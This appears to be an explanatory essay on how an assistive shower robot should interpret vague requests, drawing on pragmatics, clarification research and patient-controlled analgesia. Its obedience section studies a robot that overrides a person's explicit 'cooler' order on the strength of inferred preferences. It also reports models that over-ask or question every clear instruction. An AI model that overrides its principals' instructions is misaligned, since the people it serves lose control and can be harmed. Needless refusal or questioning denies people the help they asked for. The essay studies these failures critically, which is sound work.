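In the speaker model, someone who wants a given rise chooses particular words with probability proportional to exp(α × [ln L(rise | words) − cost(words)]), where L(rise | words) is the literal listener's probability and cost(words) is the effort of saying the words. The number α is called rationality, and a higher value means that the speaker picks the most informative phrase more reliably. If α = 1 and all phrases take equal effort, the speaker uses each phrase in proportion to L, so rescaling each row of the table above to add up to 1 gives the speaker's probabilities. In the row for +1 °C, 0.625 and 0.5 add up to 1.125, so the chance of "a little more" is 0.625/1.125 = 0.556.

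| Rise wanted | Says "a little more" | Says "more" | Says "a lot more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 °C | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 |
| +2 °C | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.471 |
| +3 °C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Finally, the pragmatic listener multiplies each prior by the chance that someone wanting that rise would say "a little more." This gives 0.5 × 0.556 = 0.278 for +1 °C and 0.3 × 0.294 = 0.088 for +2 °C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.366, gives a probability of 0.76 for +1 °C and 0.24 for +2 °C.

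The probability of +1 °C rises from 0.625 to 0.76 because the person did not say "a lot more", which someone who wanted two degrees would have said almost half the time. If this person is too polite ever to say "a lot more" to a carer, that column is removed and the same calculation gives 0.625 again, so the increase depends entirely on an assumption about how the person talks.

For a resident who nearly always ends up close to the limit, the priors might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After "a little more", the literal listener then gives +1 °C a probability of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and +2 °C a probability of 0.75. For a speaker who wants +1 °C, "a little more" and "more" have weights of 0.25 and 0.1, so the chance of saying "a little more" is 0.25/0.35 = 0.714. For a speaker who wants +2 °C, the three phrases have weights of 0.75, 0.3 and 0.333, so the chance is 0.75/1.383 = 0.542. Multiplying by the priors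 gives 0.1 × 0.714 = 0.071 for +1 °C and 0.3 × 0.542 = 0.163 for +2 °C. Rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.31 for +1 °C and 0.69 for +2 °C.

The same words now mean 40 °C instead of 39 °C. A command table can't make that distinction, and a good carer probably would for these two residents. But a robot that mixes up their records will give one of them a shower at the wrong temperature, even while working as designed.

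The model also does not work well for people who understate what they want. The second resident most often wants +3 °C, with a prior of 0.6, yet after "a little more" the probability of +3 °C is zero. The designer declared that the phrase does not fit three degrees, and multiplying any prior by zero gives zero. Someone who habitually says "a little more" when they want it much hotter can never get three degrees from one request. A designer can soften the rule, for instance by giving +3 °C a weight of 0.1 instead of 0, which raises its probability to about 0.2 for the second resident. But choosing 0.1 amounts to guessing how often people understate.

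BRIDGE does a looser version of this inference inside a language model, without explicit priors. How reliably such models pick up the relevant details is an empirical question. A designer who writes out the calculation at least has to state what the robot assumes.

### Learning what one person likes

A simple way to set the priors is to start with those of an average person and update them by counting. The designer could treat the original priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as if they recorded ten earlier showers: five at +1 °C, three at +2 °C and two at +3 °C. The robot then adds the showers it observes. If a resident takes 40 showers and settles at +2 °C in 12 of them and +3 °C in 28, the totals are 5, 15 and 30. Dividing by 50 gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the priors for the resident who likes it hot.

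At one shower a day, that takes almost six weeks. The designer could speed this up by giving the starting priors the weight of only one shower, but then a single hot shower would raise the prior for +3 °C from 0.2 to 0.6. If the resident had wanted that shower hot because they had just come in from the snow, the robot would be too likely to choose +3 °C the next morning.

Deciding what to count is harder. The robot can record the final temperature, but that is not always what the person wanted. If someone would have liked 42 °C but puts up with 41 °C, the log records 41 °C as their preference. The robot then becomes more confident in its guess about how much "a little more" means, without having learned anything. The BRIDGE study showed that a lack of complaint is weak evidence that the person is satisfied. The robot learns better from corrections, such as "no, cooler" after a rise, because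 they give it information that its own guess did not produce.

Preferences also change with illness, medication and the weather. A robot that gives forty old showers the same weight as yesterday's will be slow to detect that a resident's skin has become sensitive, but if it discounts old showers too quickly, it will learn little about what the resident usually prefers.

### When a guess should overrule an order

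A robot that knows a person's preferences well enough might serve that person better by acting on those preferences than by following orders. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) examines this possibility with a model in which a person repeatedly gives orders to a robot, which can follow each order or do something else. The person's preferences are a weighted sum of features of the outcome, such as warmth or speed, and the robot does not know the weights. The person usually orders what is best for them but sometimes makes a mistake.

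Milli and colleagues prove that when a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that infers the person's preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows every order literally, though it will sometimes disobey. It draws on many orders to infer those preferences, so occasional mistakes largely cancel out, while an obedient robot carries out each mistaken order. If the person never makes mistakes, the robot can't do better than by obeying.

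An invented example shows the advantage and the danger of inferring what a person wants. A resident tells a robot to make the shower "warmer" or "cooler", and picks the wrong word one time in five. In the robot's records, this person wants more heat nine times out of ten. If they say "cooler" today, the chance that they want heat and misspoke is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that they want it cooler and said so is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that they want heat is therefore 0.18/0.26, or 69%. A robot that acts on the most likely wish will warm the water even though the person just asked for it to be cooler. Over many showers, it will be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a robot that follows the words literally.

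Now suppose that the resident has a fever this week and wants heat only half the time, but the robot doesn't know this. It keeps heating regardless of what they say and is right 50% of the time, while the obedient robot is still right 80% of the time. In this example, overruling the resident helps only when the robot's record is a better guide to what they want than their own words, and the robot can't check that using an out-of-date record.

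Milli and colleagues find the same reversal in their simulations. A robot does little damage and tends to be more obedient when its model includes features the person does not care about, but it can do worse than a robot that simply obeys when its model leaves out something the person does care about. They conclude that robots should decide intelligently when to follow orders but err on the side of obedience. For example, a shower robot whose model includes temperature and flow but not the sore on the resident's back would treat every request for cooler water to protect the sore as a slip of the tongue.

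The percentages in the example also don't account for some mistakes being worse than others. If heating the water for someone who wants it cooler is more than 2.25 times as bad as cooling it for someone who wants it warmer, the robot should obey "cooler" even with the correct records, since 0.18/0.08 = 2.25. For a frail person under hot water, wrongly heating it seems more than 2.25 times as bad.

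"Cooler" gives a clear direction, so a robot that heats the water is contradicting the order. "A little more" is incomplete, and the robot has to get missing details, such as the exact amount, from elsewhere. Using a record of past showers to choose between one degree and two is therefore much easier to defend than using it to decide that the person meant the opposite of what they said.

### What AI companies tell their models

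Companies that make general-purpose language models face the same choice. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out Anthropic's wish that its Claude models interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, including standards the person would never think to mention, without assuming too much about what they "really" want. If the request is genuinely ambiguous, it should ask.

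In the shower example, turning the tap by a barely perceptible tenth of a degree would be too literal a reading of "a little more", and deciding that the person would be happier with a bath would be too liberal. Both mistakes are easy to avoid. Choosing between one degree and two is harder, because both fall between these extremes and the guidance doesn't specify an amount.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to strict rules, because rules fail in situations that their writers did not foresee. But they accept that rules make the most sense where mistakes are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, and the risk of a scald in the bathroom seems to be such a case. Their document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and they note that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so it might not govern the model in a care robot.

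The 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's guidance for its models, gives an example of following an instruction too literally, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and use good judgment where those instructions don't cover the situation, while staying faithful to what people intend.

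Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to the dispute over the shower. OpenAI writes there that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate, but that one which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how the person might respond to facts they have overlooked, and raise those facts when appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A shower robot that followed this advice could say, "You felt faint at 40 degrees last week," and let the person choose.

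The new edition also has a section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, models should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. That is a good rule for the resident with a fever. A history of forty hot showers can help the system decide how much "a little more" is, but it shouldn't override the request for "cooler".

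These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies admit that their models fall short. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the revision, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. "A little more" is an everyday hard case, because several answers are reasonable and the harm from a bad choice depends on whose skin the water touches.

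### Mistakes the user cannot see

Even when a system is good at inferring what people mean, its mistakes are harder for them to identify than a command table's. Someone who says "warmer" and gets cooler water knows that something is wrong. But if they say "a little more" and the water becomes two degrees hotter, they can't tell whether the robot misheard them, relied on its record of their last shower, confused them with the resident next door or counted two degrees as a little. They may not even notice that it chose an interpretation. If they object, they can only object to the temperature, so the false assumption behind it stays in the context model and will affect tomorrow's shower as well.

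The robot can address this by saying how it has interpreted the request as it acts: "Two degrees warmer, like yesterday." This takes a couple of seconds and, unlike a question, doesn't make the person wait or answer. It also tells them the quantity and the reason, which are the two things most likely to be wrong. A resident who wanted more water can say so at once, and one who was not in the shower yesterday learns that the robot is using somebody else's record. The delay in the hose causes trouble elsewhere, but here it lets the person hear about the hotter water before it arrives.

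If a language model first chooses the action and then writes a separate explanation, the two may not match. The robot might announce a one-degree increase and add two degrees. A designer can avoid this by taking the number in the announcement from the command sent to the valve, and the reason from the record the robot looked up. This is straightforward for a system with explicit priors but much harder for one in which a large language model weighs everything at once. The number can still come from the valve command, but there may be no single record to supply the reason.

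Not everyone will hear or understand the announcement, either. Running water is loud, many older people take out their hearing aids before they wash, and a person with dementia may not connect "two degrees warmer" with what they feel a few seconds later. Announcing the change also goes against OpenAI's advice, which in Mowshowitz's account is that models should work remembered information into their answers silently or naturally where they can. That suits conversation, since few people want a chatbot to recite what it remembers about them. But in a shower, the robot should say what it remembers, because the person may be the only one who knows that the memory is wrong.

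## Third answer: ask before acting

Even if the robot has complete records and an accurate thermometer and has heard every word, it can't tell whether a person in the shower who says "a little more" wants more heat or more water this morning. Forty earlier showers make one answer more likely, but only the person knows, and they can say so in a second or two. Liu and Yang (2026) make the same point about medicine in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*. A camera can show a robot which boxes are on the table, but not which one a person wants for a reason they haven't given.

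Asking also works on a resident's first morning, when the robot has no records. Later, an out-of-date record does less harm because the resident's new answer replaces it.

### Three kinds of check

Besides clarification and confirmation, a robot can use read-back, repeating the words it heard. Each of the three checks catches different errors. A nurse who takes a doctor's order by telephone reads it back so that "fifteen" does not become "fifty".

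| Check | In the shower | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | "Would you like it warmer, or more water?" | The robot would have picked the wrong reading | The right reading is not on offer |
| Confirmation | "I'll make it one degree warmer. All right?" | The robot has the wrong reading or amount, even if it was sure | The person says yes without listening |
| Read-back | "You said 'a little more'." | The robot misheard a word | The robot heard the words but misunderstood them |

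Read-back is valuable for a number on a drug pump but nearly useless for "a little more", because the robot can repeat the words perfectly without interpreting them. Confirmation resembles the announcement "Two degrees warmer, like yesterday", but the robot waits for a yes before changing the temperature. If the person doesn't hear, the water stays as it is, whereas after an announcement it gets hotter anyway.

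### What a question is worth

Every question delays the shower and takes some effort to answer, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask. It can estimate the expected harm of each thing it might do by multiplying the harm of each possible mistake by its probability, then choose the option with the least expected harm.

Take the resident from the previous section who probably wants one degree. The robot knows that they mean heat, and gives a rise of 1 °C a probability of 0.76 and a rise of 2 °C a probability of 0.24. Suppose that water one degree too cool costs 1, water one degree too hot costs 10, and a question costs 0.5. Then:

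- Raising the temperature by 1 °C costs 0.24 × 1 = 0.24.
- Raising it by 2 °C costs 0.76 × 10 = 7.6.
- Asking costs 0.5, if the person gives a clear answer.

The robot should add one degree without asking. If that is too little, the person can say "a little more" again.

Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the person meant a stronger flow, and that heating the water by mistake carries a penalty of 5. Acting on the heat reading has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so asking is better, with a penalty of 0.5. (If the answer is "warmer", the robot still has to choose the number of degrees, but that adds the same small amount to both options.) With these penalties, the robot should ask whenever the chance that the person meant flow is above 0.1, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

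These figures are invented, and a designer would have to defend each of them. They illustrate that the decision to ask depends on more than how unsure the robot is. It is about equally unsure in both cases, at 24% and 30%, but only one of the mistakes would be serious. The rule can also give different results for different people. For the resident who likes it hot, the robot gave +2 °C a probability of 0.69. The expected loss is then 0.69 for adding one degree and 3.1 for adding two, so the robot should ask this resident "One degree or two?" although it would not ask the first resident.

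The robot may also mishear the reply. If it mishears one reply in ten, asking about heat or flow has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, which is still lower than the 1.5 expected without asking. If it mishears one in five, the expected loss rises to 1.5 and asking has no advantage.

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. An agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts if there is no such question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in a similar way, asking when even their best available action risks turning out much worse than the one they would choose if they knew everything.

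In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) consider a simulated robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, the wrong one a total penalty of 11, and a question a penalty of 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so the robot should ask when p is below about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask (5.4 against 7.0), and one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8). If the penalty for a question is 6 instead of 3, the robot should ask only when p is below about 0.24.

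They then gave this choice to six openly available models that process images and text, and told them the penalties. None adjusted sensibly to the penalty for asking. Qwen2.5-VL always asked, whatever the penalty, while Llama 3.2 asked in 19 to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence did not help either. Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. Still, Pathak and Krishna's recommendation to base the decision on measured accuracy and explicit penalties, and to ignore the model's stated confidence, seems right for any model that nobody has tested.

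### KnowNo

The cost rule needs probabilities, and a language model's own probabilities may be badly off. KnowNo, the framework that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced, deals with this by checking the model's scores against examples where the right answer is known. One of their cases is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The method has four steps:

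1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. Before the robot goes into use, its designers do the same for a set of example situations, usually 400, and mark the right option in each. They then set a threshold that the right option passes in the desired share of examples. For a target of 85%, the basic method requires it to pass in 341 of the 400.
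4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that passes the threshold. If one is left it acts, and otherwise it asks.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.2. After "a little more", the model gives "warmer" 0.55, "more water" 0.25, "longer" 0.12, "move the spray" 0.05 and "not listed" 0.03. Two options pass, so the robot asks whether the person wants warmer water or more of it. If "warmer" had scored 0.85, no other option would have passed, and the robot would have made the water warmer without asking.

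This uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. If the new situations resemble the examples, the set will contain the right option at least 85% of the time, and the person can then pick it. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, because the set then keeps more options and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the robot still met its target but needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

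The guarantee leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that the robot has described the scene correctly, that people answer faithfully and that the chosen action succeeds. In the kitchen tests, with a target of 85%, the robot planned the right action 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.
- It applies only to situations like those in the examples. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tests ways for robots to decide when to call for help, notes that such guarantees formally hold only when the calibration and test data come from the same distribution. A shower robot calibrated on healthy volunteers has no guarantee for a resident with dementia.
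- It is an average. A robot could meet 85% overall and do much worse on the few requests that matter most.
- It counts all mistakes equally, so water that is two degrees too hot is no worse than water that is one degree too cool.

KnowNo did fairly well at reducing needless questions. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, it completed 74% of the tasks against a target of 75%, and asked questions at 58% of steps. A simpler method that added up the model's scores without calibration asked at 72% of steps, with about the same success rate. A robot that never asked completed 38% of the tasks.

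The test most relevant to the shower used phrases such as "a few blocks" and "some blocks", where the person meant either two or three. At a target of 85%, the robot asked in 79% of these trials, compared with 18% when the only difficulty was an odd name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. So KnowNo can handle a vague quantity if there are only two candidates, but mostly by asking. Sun and colleagues' complaint that KnowNo overlooks vagueness still applies to a continuous range of temperatures.

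### After KnowNo

Later researchers have mostly tried to relax these assumptions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can always do what it has chosen. The system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then scores the descriptions along with "none of the above". If several options score high enough, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" does, the problem is the robot's own ability, so it asks a person to guide its arm.

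They also found overconfidence that calibration handles badly. Someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten movements use the right-hand hole. The model confidently picks the right, even though the person may be left-handed. Calibration can make up for this only by keeping so many options that the robot asks too often. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list what the person might want, with a probability for each, and only then score the movements. A shower robot might likewise list heat, flow and time as possible meanings of "a little more" before considering what its valve can do.

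*CoFineLLM* (2025) takes a different route and fine-tunes the language model itself for use with conformal prediction.

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) describes a system that estimates the chance that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then uses penalties for wrong choices to decide whether to carry it out, ask or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one, and 2 for asking about an unsafe one, since the person may insist and the robot may give in. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and p is the chance that it is clear, the expected penalty is 20(1 − p) for acting and p + 2(1 − p) for asking. Acting has the lower expected penalty only if p is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, p only has to be above 5/6. A care home that worries more about scalds can raise the penalty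 of 20 without retraining anything.

In tests on written household instructions, this approach had an average cost of 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods. Its advantage was less consistent on other kinds of robot task, but it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions across all the tests. Derner also tried estimating confidence from ten sampled answers alone. With two of the six model set-ups, that version never carried out a clear instruction, even when all ten answers agreed it was clear, so a robot using it to help someone shower would question every instruction while the person got cold.

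### Looking before asking

Some facts are missing only because the robot hasn't looked. Liu and Yang put a camera on a robot arm and let a model choose between taking another look, asking a question and selecting an object. In nine tabletop scenes, they compared this system with two versions that could ask but not move the camera, and a third that guessed. Each method had one trial per scene, 36 in total, so the study is closer to a demonstration of the approach than a measurement of how well it works.

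In two of the scenes, the user wanted a medicine box that was outside the camera's first view, and only the robot that could look around found it. In one of these scenes, a robot with a fixed camera asked whether the user wanted the white object on the left or a black one. Neither was the medicine box, but the user picked the white one and the robot selected it. A question that leaves out the right answer can therefore make a mistake more likely, because people tend to choose from what they are offered.

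Looking can also waste time. To tell two volumes of the same book apart, the robot moved its camera 16 times, while the two versions that could ask questions needed only one each.

In the shower, the robot can learn from a flow sensor that the valve is fully open, in which case it needn't ask about a stronger flow. A camera may show that the spray has slipped off the person's shoulder. Checking sensors requires almost no effort from the person, so the robot should generally do it before asking. But no sensor can show whether someone who could have either more heat or more water would prefer heat.

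Pathak and Krishna found that when an object slipped from the gripper, force readings identified the cause 99% of the time, while the best image classifier did so 55% of the time. Given the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six models diagnosed these failures better than always guessing the same cause would. For four of the six, once asking a question carried a penalty of 6 or more, the best choice was to read the robot's own sensors, which carried a penalty of 0.5.

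### Choosing and wording the question

If the robot asks, it can choose the question that should remove the most uncertainty. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one possibility is certain and rises as the probabilities even out. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), for each candidate question, the robot calculates the entropy that would remain after each possible answer and averages over the answers. It then picks the question with the largest expected drop. It asks only if its uncertainty exceeds the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls, so the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row.

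Combining the two shower examples gives a probability of 0.3 for more flow, 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.53 for one degree warmer and 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.17 for two degrees warmer. The entropy is about 1.44 bits. Asking "Warmer, or more water?" would remove 0.88 bits on average, while asking "Do you want it two degrees warmer?" would remove 0.65, so the robot should start with the first question.

But information gain doesn't measure how useful an answer is. If the robot had no idea which of two equally good soaps the person preferred, asking about soap would remove a full bit of uncertainty, so the robot would choose that question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore ranks questions by how much better the agent could act after hearing the answer, and uses a version based on information gain for comparison. Ranking by value is clearly better for a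 robot that controls hot water.

*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) separates deciding whether to ask from choosing what to ask. Its system answers questions about pictures, such as whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year. The answer depends on the hemisphere, so the useful question is where the photo was taken. In training, the system earns a reward if the reply changes its final answer and is penalized for rephrasing the original question. In the shower, "How much more?" would fail both tests, since it repeats the request and is unlikely to get a more exact answer.

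Most people seem to want a robot to list the options only when there are few. In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz asked 30 people online to imagine telling a robot to pick up a mug when there were several. With two mugs, 70% preferred the robot to name both. With three, only 20% wanted them all named, and the rest preferred "Which mug would you like?" 80% chose "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" over "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?", perhaps partly because the first shows that the robot has understood the request. The study was small and used imagined situations, and someone with dementia may find three named options easier than an open question.

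*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) limits the options in a question to things its household robot can do and places it knows, so the robot doesn't make offers it would have to withdraw. At 41 °C, for example, the shower robot should say that the water is at its limit instead of offering to make it warmer. Ending the question with "or something else?" helps when the list omits what the user wants.

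The robot also has to understand the reply. In one of Liu and Yang's trials, a robot asked whether the user meant the object with a colourful pattern. The user answered with the name of the medicine, and the robot repeated its question word for word. Pathak and Krishna found that for two of the four models they checked, success after asking fell from just under 80% to around 50% when the simulated person answered in ordinary language instead of the robot's own terms. When asked "Warmer, or more water?", a resident may well reply "My shoulders are freezing", which could mean that the water is too cold, the flow is too weak or the spray is pointing the wrong way.

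### Doubts the robot does not have

The main weakness of this approach is that a system asks only about doubts it has. Suppose the true chance that the person wants more flow is 0.3, but the robot has opened the wrong resident's record and estimates it at 0.02. It calculates the expected loss from acting as 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, which is below the 0.5 threshold for asking, so it follows the rule correctly and heats the water without asking. The same happens if the robot never considers that "a little more" may have been meant for the daughter in the doorway.

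Asking a question may not expose a robot's mistaken belief. Pathak and Krishna recorded questions from two models, and neither model ever simply asked "What went wrong?" All of Cosmos-Reason2's questions, and 97% of Qwen2.5-VL's questions about objects it could not find, asked for confirmation of a cause the model had already hypothesized.

A designer can respond by requiring confirmation for some actions, such as any rise above 39 °C or any extra dose from a pump, however sure the robot is. A robot with the wrong record then still has to say "I'll make it two degrees warmer, to 40. All right?", and a person who wanted more water can say no. Derner's thresholds have nearly the same effect when the penalty for an unsafe action is very high, but unlike a fixed rule, they depend on the robot's estimate of the danger.

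Asking first works well for a short list of dangerous actions, but someone has to draw up the list, and people may stop listening to the questions if it is long. The question also has to include the number, because someone who wanted one degree would say yes to "Shall I make it warmer?" when the system was about to add two. Even with the number, the person has to agree to 40 °C before feeling it.

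## Fourth answer: act in small steps within fixed limits

The fourth answer is for the robot to treat "a little more" as a direction. It warms the water by a small fixed amount and waits until the person has felt the change. If they ask again, it warms the water by the same amount. If they say "too hot", it cools the water by that amount, and if they say nothing, it keeps the temperature where it is. This works because a person can feel whether water is too hot, even if they would have no idea what 40 °C feels like when asked to approve it.

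With this method, neither the robot nor the person has to know beforehand how much "a little" is. But each step must be harmless on its own, and the person must be able to undo a step or stop the robot at any moment.

Most people are comfortable over a range of temperatures, and a step should be no wider than that range so that the robot can't jump over it. Someone who is comfortable between 39 and 40 °C gets there from 38 °C with a single step of 1 °C. With steps of 2.5 °C, the water would alternate between 38 and 40.5 °C and never be comfortable. The designer therefore needs only a rough idea of how wide people's comfort ranges are, which is much less information than a robot needs to infer what a particular person wants on a particular morning.

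Errors in the robot's records also do less harm. If the robot has opened the wrong resident's file, it still adds only one degree, and the resident can correct the temperature with their next remark.

### The water in the hose

The loop works only if the person has felt the last step before asking for the next. Suppose warmer water takes 12 seconds to travel from the valve to the skin, and the person wants 39 °C and repeats "a little more" every four seconds until they feel a change. The robot raises or lowers the temperature by 1 °C each time they speak.

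| Seconds | The person says | Set at the valve | Felt on the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "A little more" | 39 °C | 38 °C |
| 4 | "A little more" | 40 °C | 38 °C |
| 8 | "A little more" | 41 °C | 38 °C |
| 12 | Nothing | 41 °C | 39 °C |
| 16 | "Too hot" | 40 °C | 40 °C |
| 20 | "Too hot" | 39 °C | 41 °C |
| 24 | "Too hot" | 38 °C | 41 °C |
| 28 | "Too hot" | 37 °C | 40 °C |
| 32 | Nothing | 37 °C | 39 °C |
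| 36 | "A little more" | 38 °C | 38 °C |
| 40 | "A little more" | 39 °C | 37 °C |

The person asks for three steps before feeling the first, so they get 41 °C instead of 39 °C. The delay then makes them overcorrect, and 40 seconds after the first request the water is colder than when they started. In general, the number of steps requested too early is the delay divided by the time between requests, rounded up, minus one. Here that is 12/4 − 1 = 2.

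If the robot waits 12 seconds between steps, the person feels 39 °C at 12 seconds and stops asking. Someone who wanted 41 °C gets it after 36 seconds instead of 20, which seems an acceptable delay.

The robot should discard requests for more heat that arrive during the wait, perhaps replying "it's on its way". If it queued them, it would add the same three degrees, only more slowly. "Stop" and "too hot" should take effect immediately, because briefly cool water is much less harmful than a scald.

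A fixed wait can also be too short. If the pipe and hose hold 1.6 litres and the water flows at 8 litres a minute, warmer water takes 12 seconds to arrive. At 4 litres a minute it takes 24 seconds, so a robot that still waits only 12 will again accept a second request before the person has felt the first step. The robot should calculate the wait from the flow, or start counting only when a thermometer in the shower head registers the change.

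### Pain relief at the press of a button

Hospitals have used this loop for decades to give opioids, which are far more dangerous than warm water. In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), a patient in pain after surgery presses a button, and a pump delivers a small dose of an opioid such as morphine into a vein. *Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* (Fazio and Firestone, 2020) lists the settings that staff have to program: the drug's concentration, a first loading dose, the dose per press, any constant background flow, and a lockout interval during which further presses do nothing. The lockout usually lasts 6 to 15 minutes and helps prevent "dose stacking", in which a patient takes another dose before feeling the last one.

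The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *PCA by Proxy* (2005) describes an order for 2 mg of morphine to start, then 1 mg per press, no more than once every 10 minutes and no more than 6 mg an hour. A patient who pressed at 9:00, 9:03 and 9:11 would get two doses, because the second press falls within the 10-minute lockout. The hourly maximum adds nothing here, since the lockout already allows only six doses an hour. With a 6-minute lockout, the maximum would matter, because the patient could otherwise take ten doses an hour.

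Patients process and respond to opioids very differently, which makes the right dose hard to predict. According to *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain* (Motamed, 2022), PCA minimises the effect of these differences. As with the shower, the patient finds the right amount by feeling it.

The trial results are favourable but modest. Cochrane's *Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus non-patient controlled opioid analgesia* pooled 49 randomised trials with 3,412 patients, comparing the pumps with methods such as a nurse giving the drug on request:

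| Outcome | With the pump | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain over the first 24 hours, on a 100-point scale | 9 points lower | |
| Opioid use in the first 24 hours, as morphine | 7 mg higher | |
| Patients satisfied | 81% | 61% |
| Patients with itching | 15% | 8% |

Other side effects were about equally common, and patients stayed in hospital equally long. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate to low quality, and other reviews found less benefit. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* cites a pooled analysis of adult trials in which the pumps relieved pain no better than intravenous opioids given by a nurse. In *Oral Versus Patient-Controlled Opioids Analgesia for Total Knee and Hip Arthroplasty*, Kahlon, Dhillon and colleagues pooled nine trials with 726 patients and found little or no difference in pain between the pumps and opioids taken by mouth.

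So patients who adjust their own dose in small steps do about as well as patients whose dose a professional chooses, or slightly better, and they like it more. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the small steps, and some of the benefit may come from not having to wait for a nurse.

A 2008 study in *The Joint Commission Journal on Quality and Patient Safety* found that errors with patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) were four times as likely to harm the patient as other medication errors, according to *Patient-controlled pain med can increase risk of errors*. Fazio and Firestone attribute the overwhelming majority of PCA errors to human factors, such as entering the wrong dose or concentration.

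#### When somebody else presses

Besides the pump's settings, the patient's drowsiness also acts as a safeguard. A patient who has had too much opioid becomes drowsy and stops pressing the button, so the pump stops delivering the drug before breathing slows dangerously. This safeguard is lost if a relative or nurse presses the button instead.

The 6 mg order above was for a 72-year-old woman who had just had cancer surgery. She was barely responsive and could not say whether she was in pain, but nurses pressed the button for her over the next 48 hours. The order's limits allowed up to 288 mg in that time. Her heart and breathing stopped, and she died months later without regaining consciousness. In another of the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's cases, a doctor found a patient's boyfriend pressing the button, and the patient's blood oxygen had fallen to 40%. Of 15 such errors in a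 national database, 12 involved family members, two a nurse and one a pharmacist.

Some hospitals do allow it under their own rules. UW Health, for example, tells families that a relative or caregiver may have permission to press when the patient looks to be in pain. But an observer can't judge the pain as well as the patient who feels it. Similarly, when the daughter in the bathroom doorway says "a little more" on her mother's behalf, she can't feel the water, whatever authority she has. The system can take a step at her request, but it can't treat the request as confirmation that the last step was comfortable.

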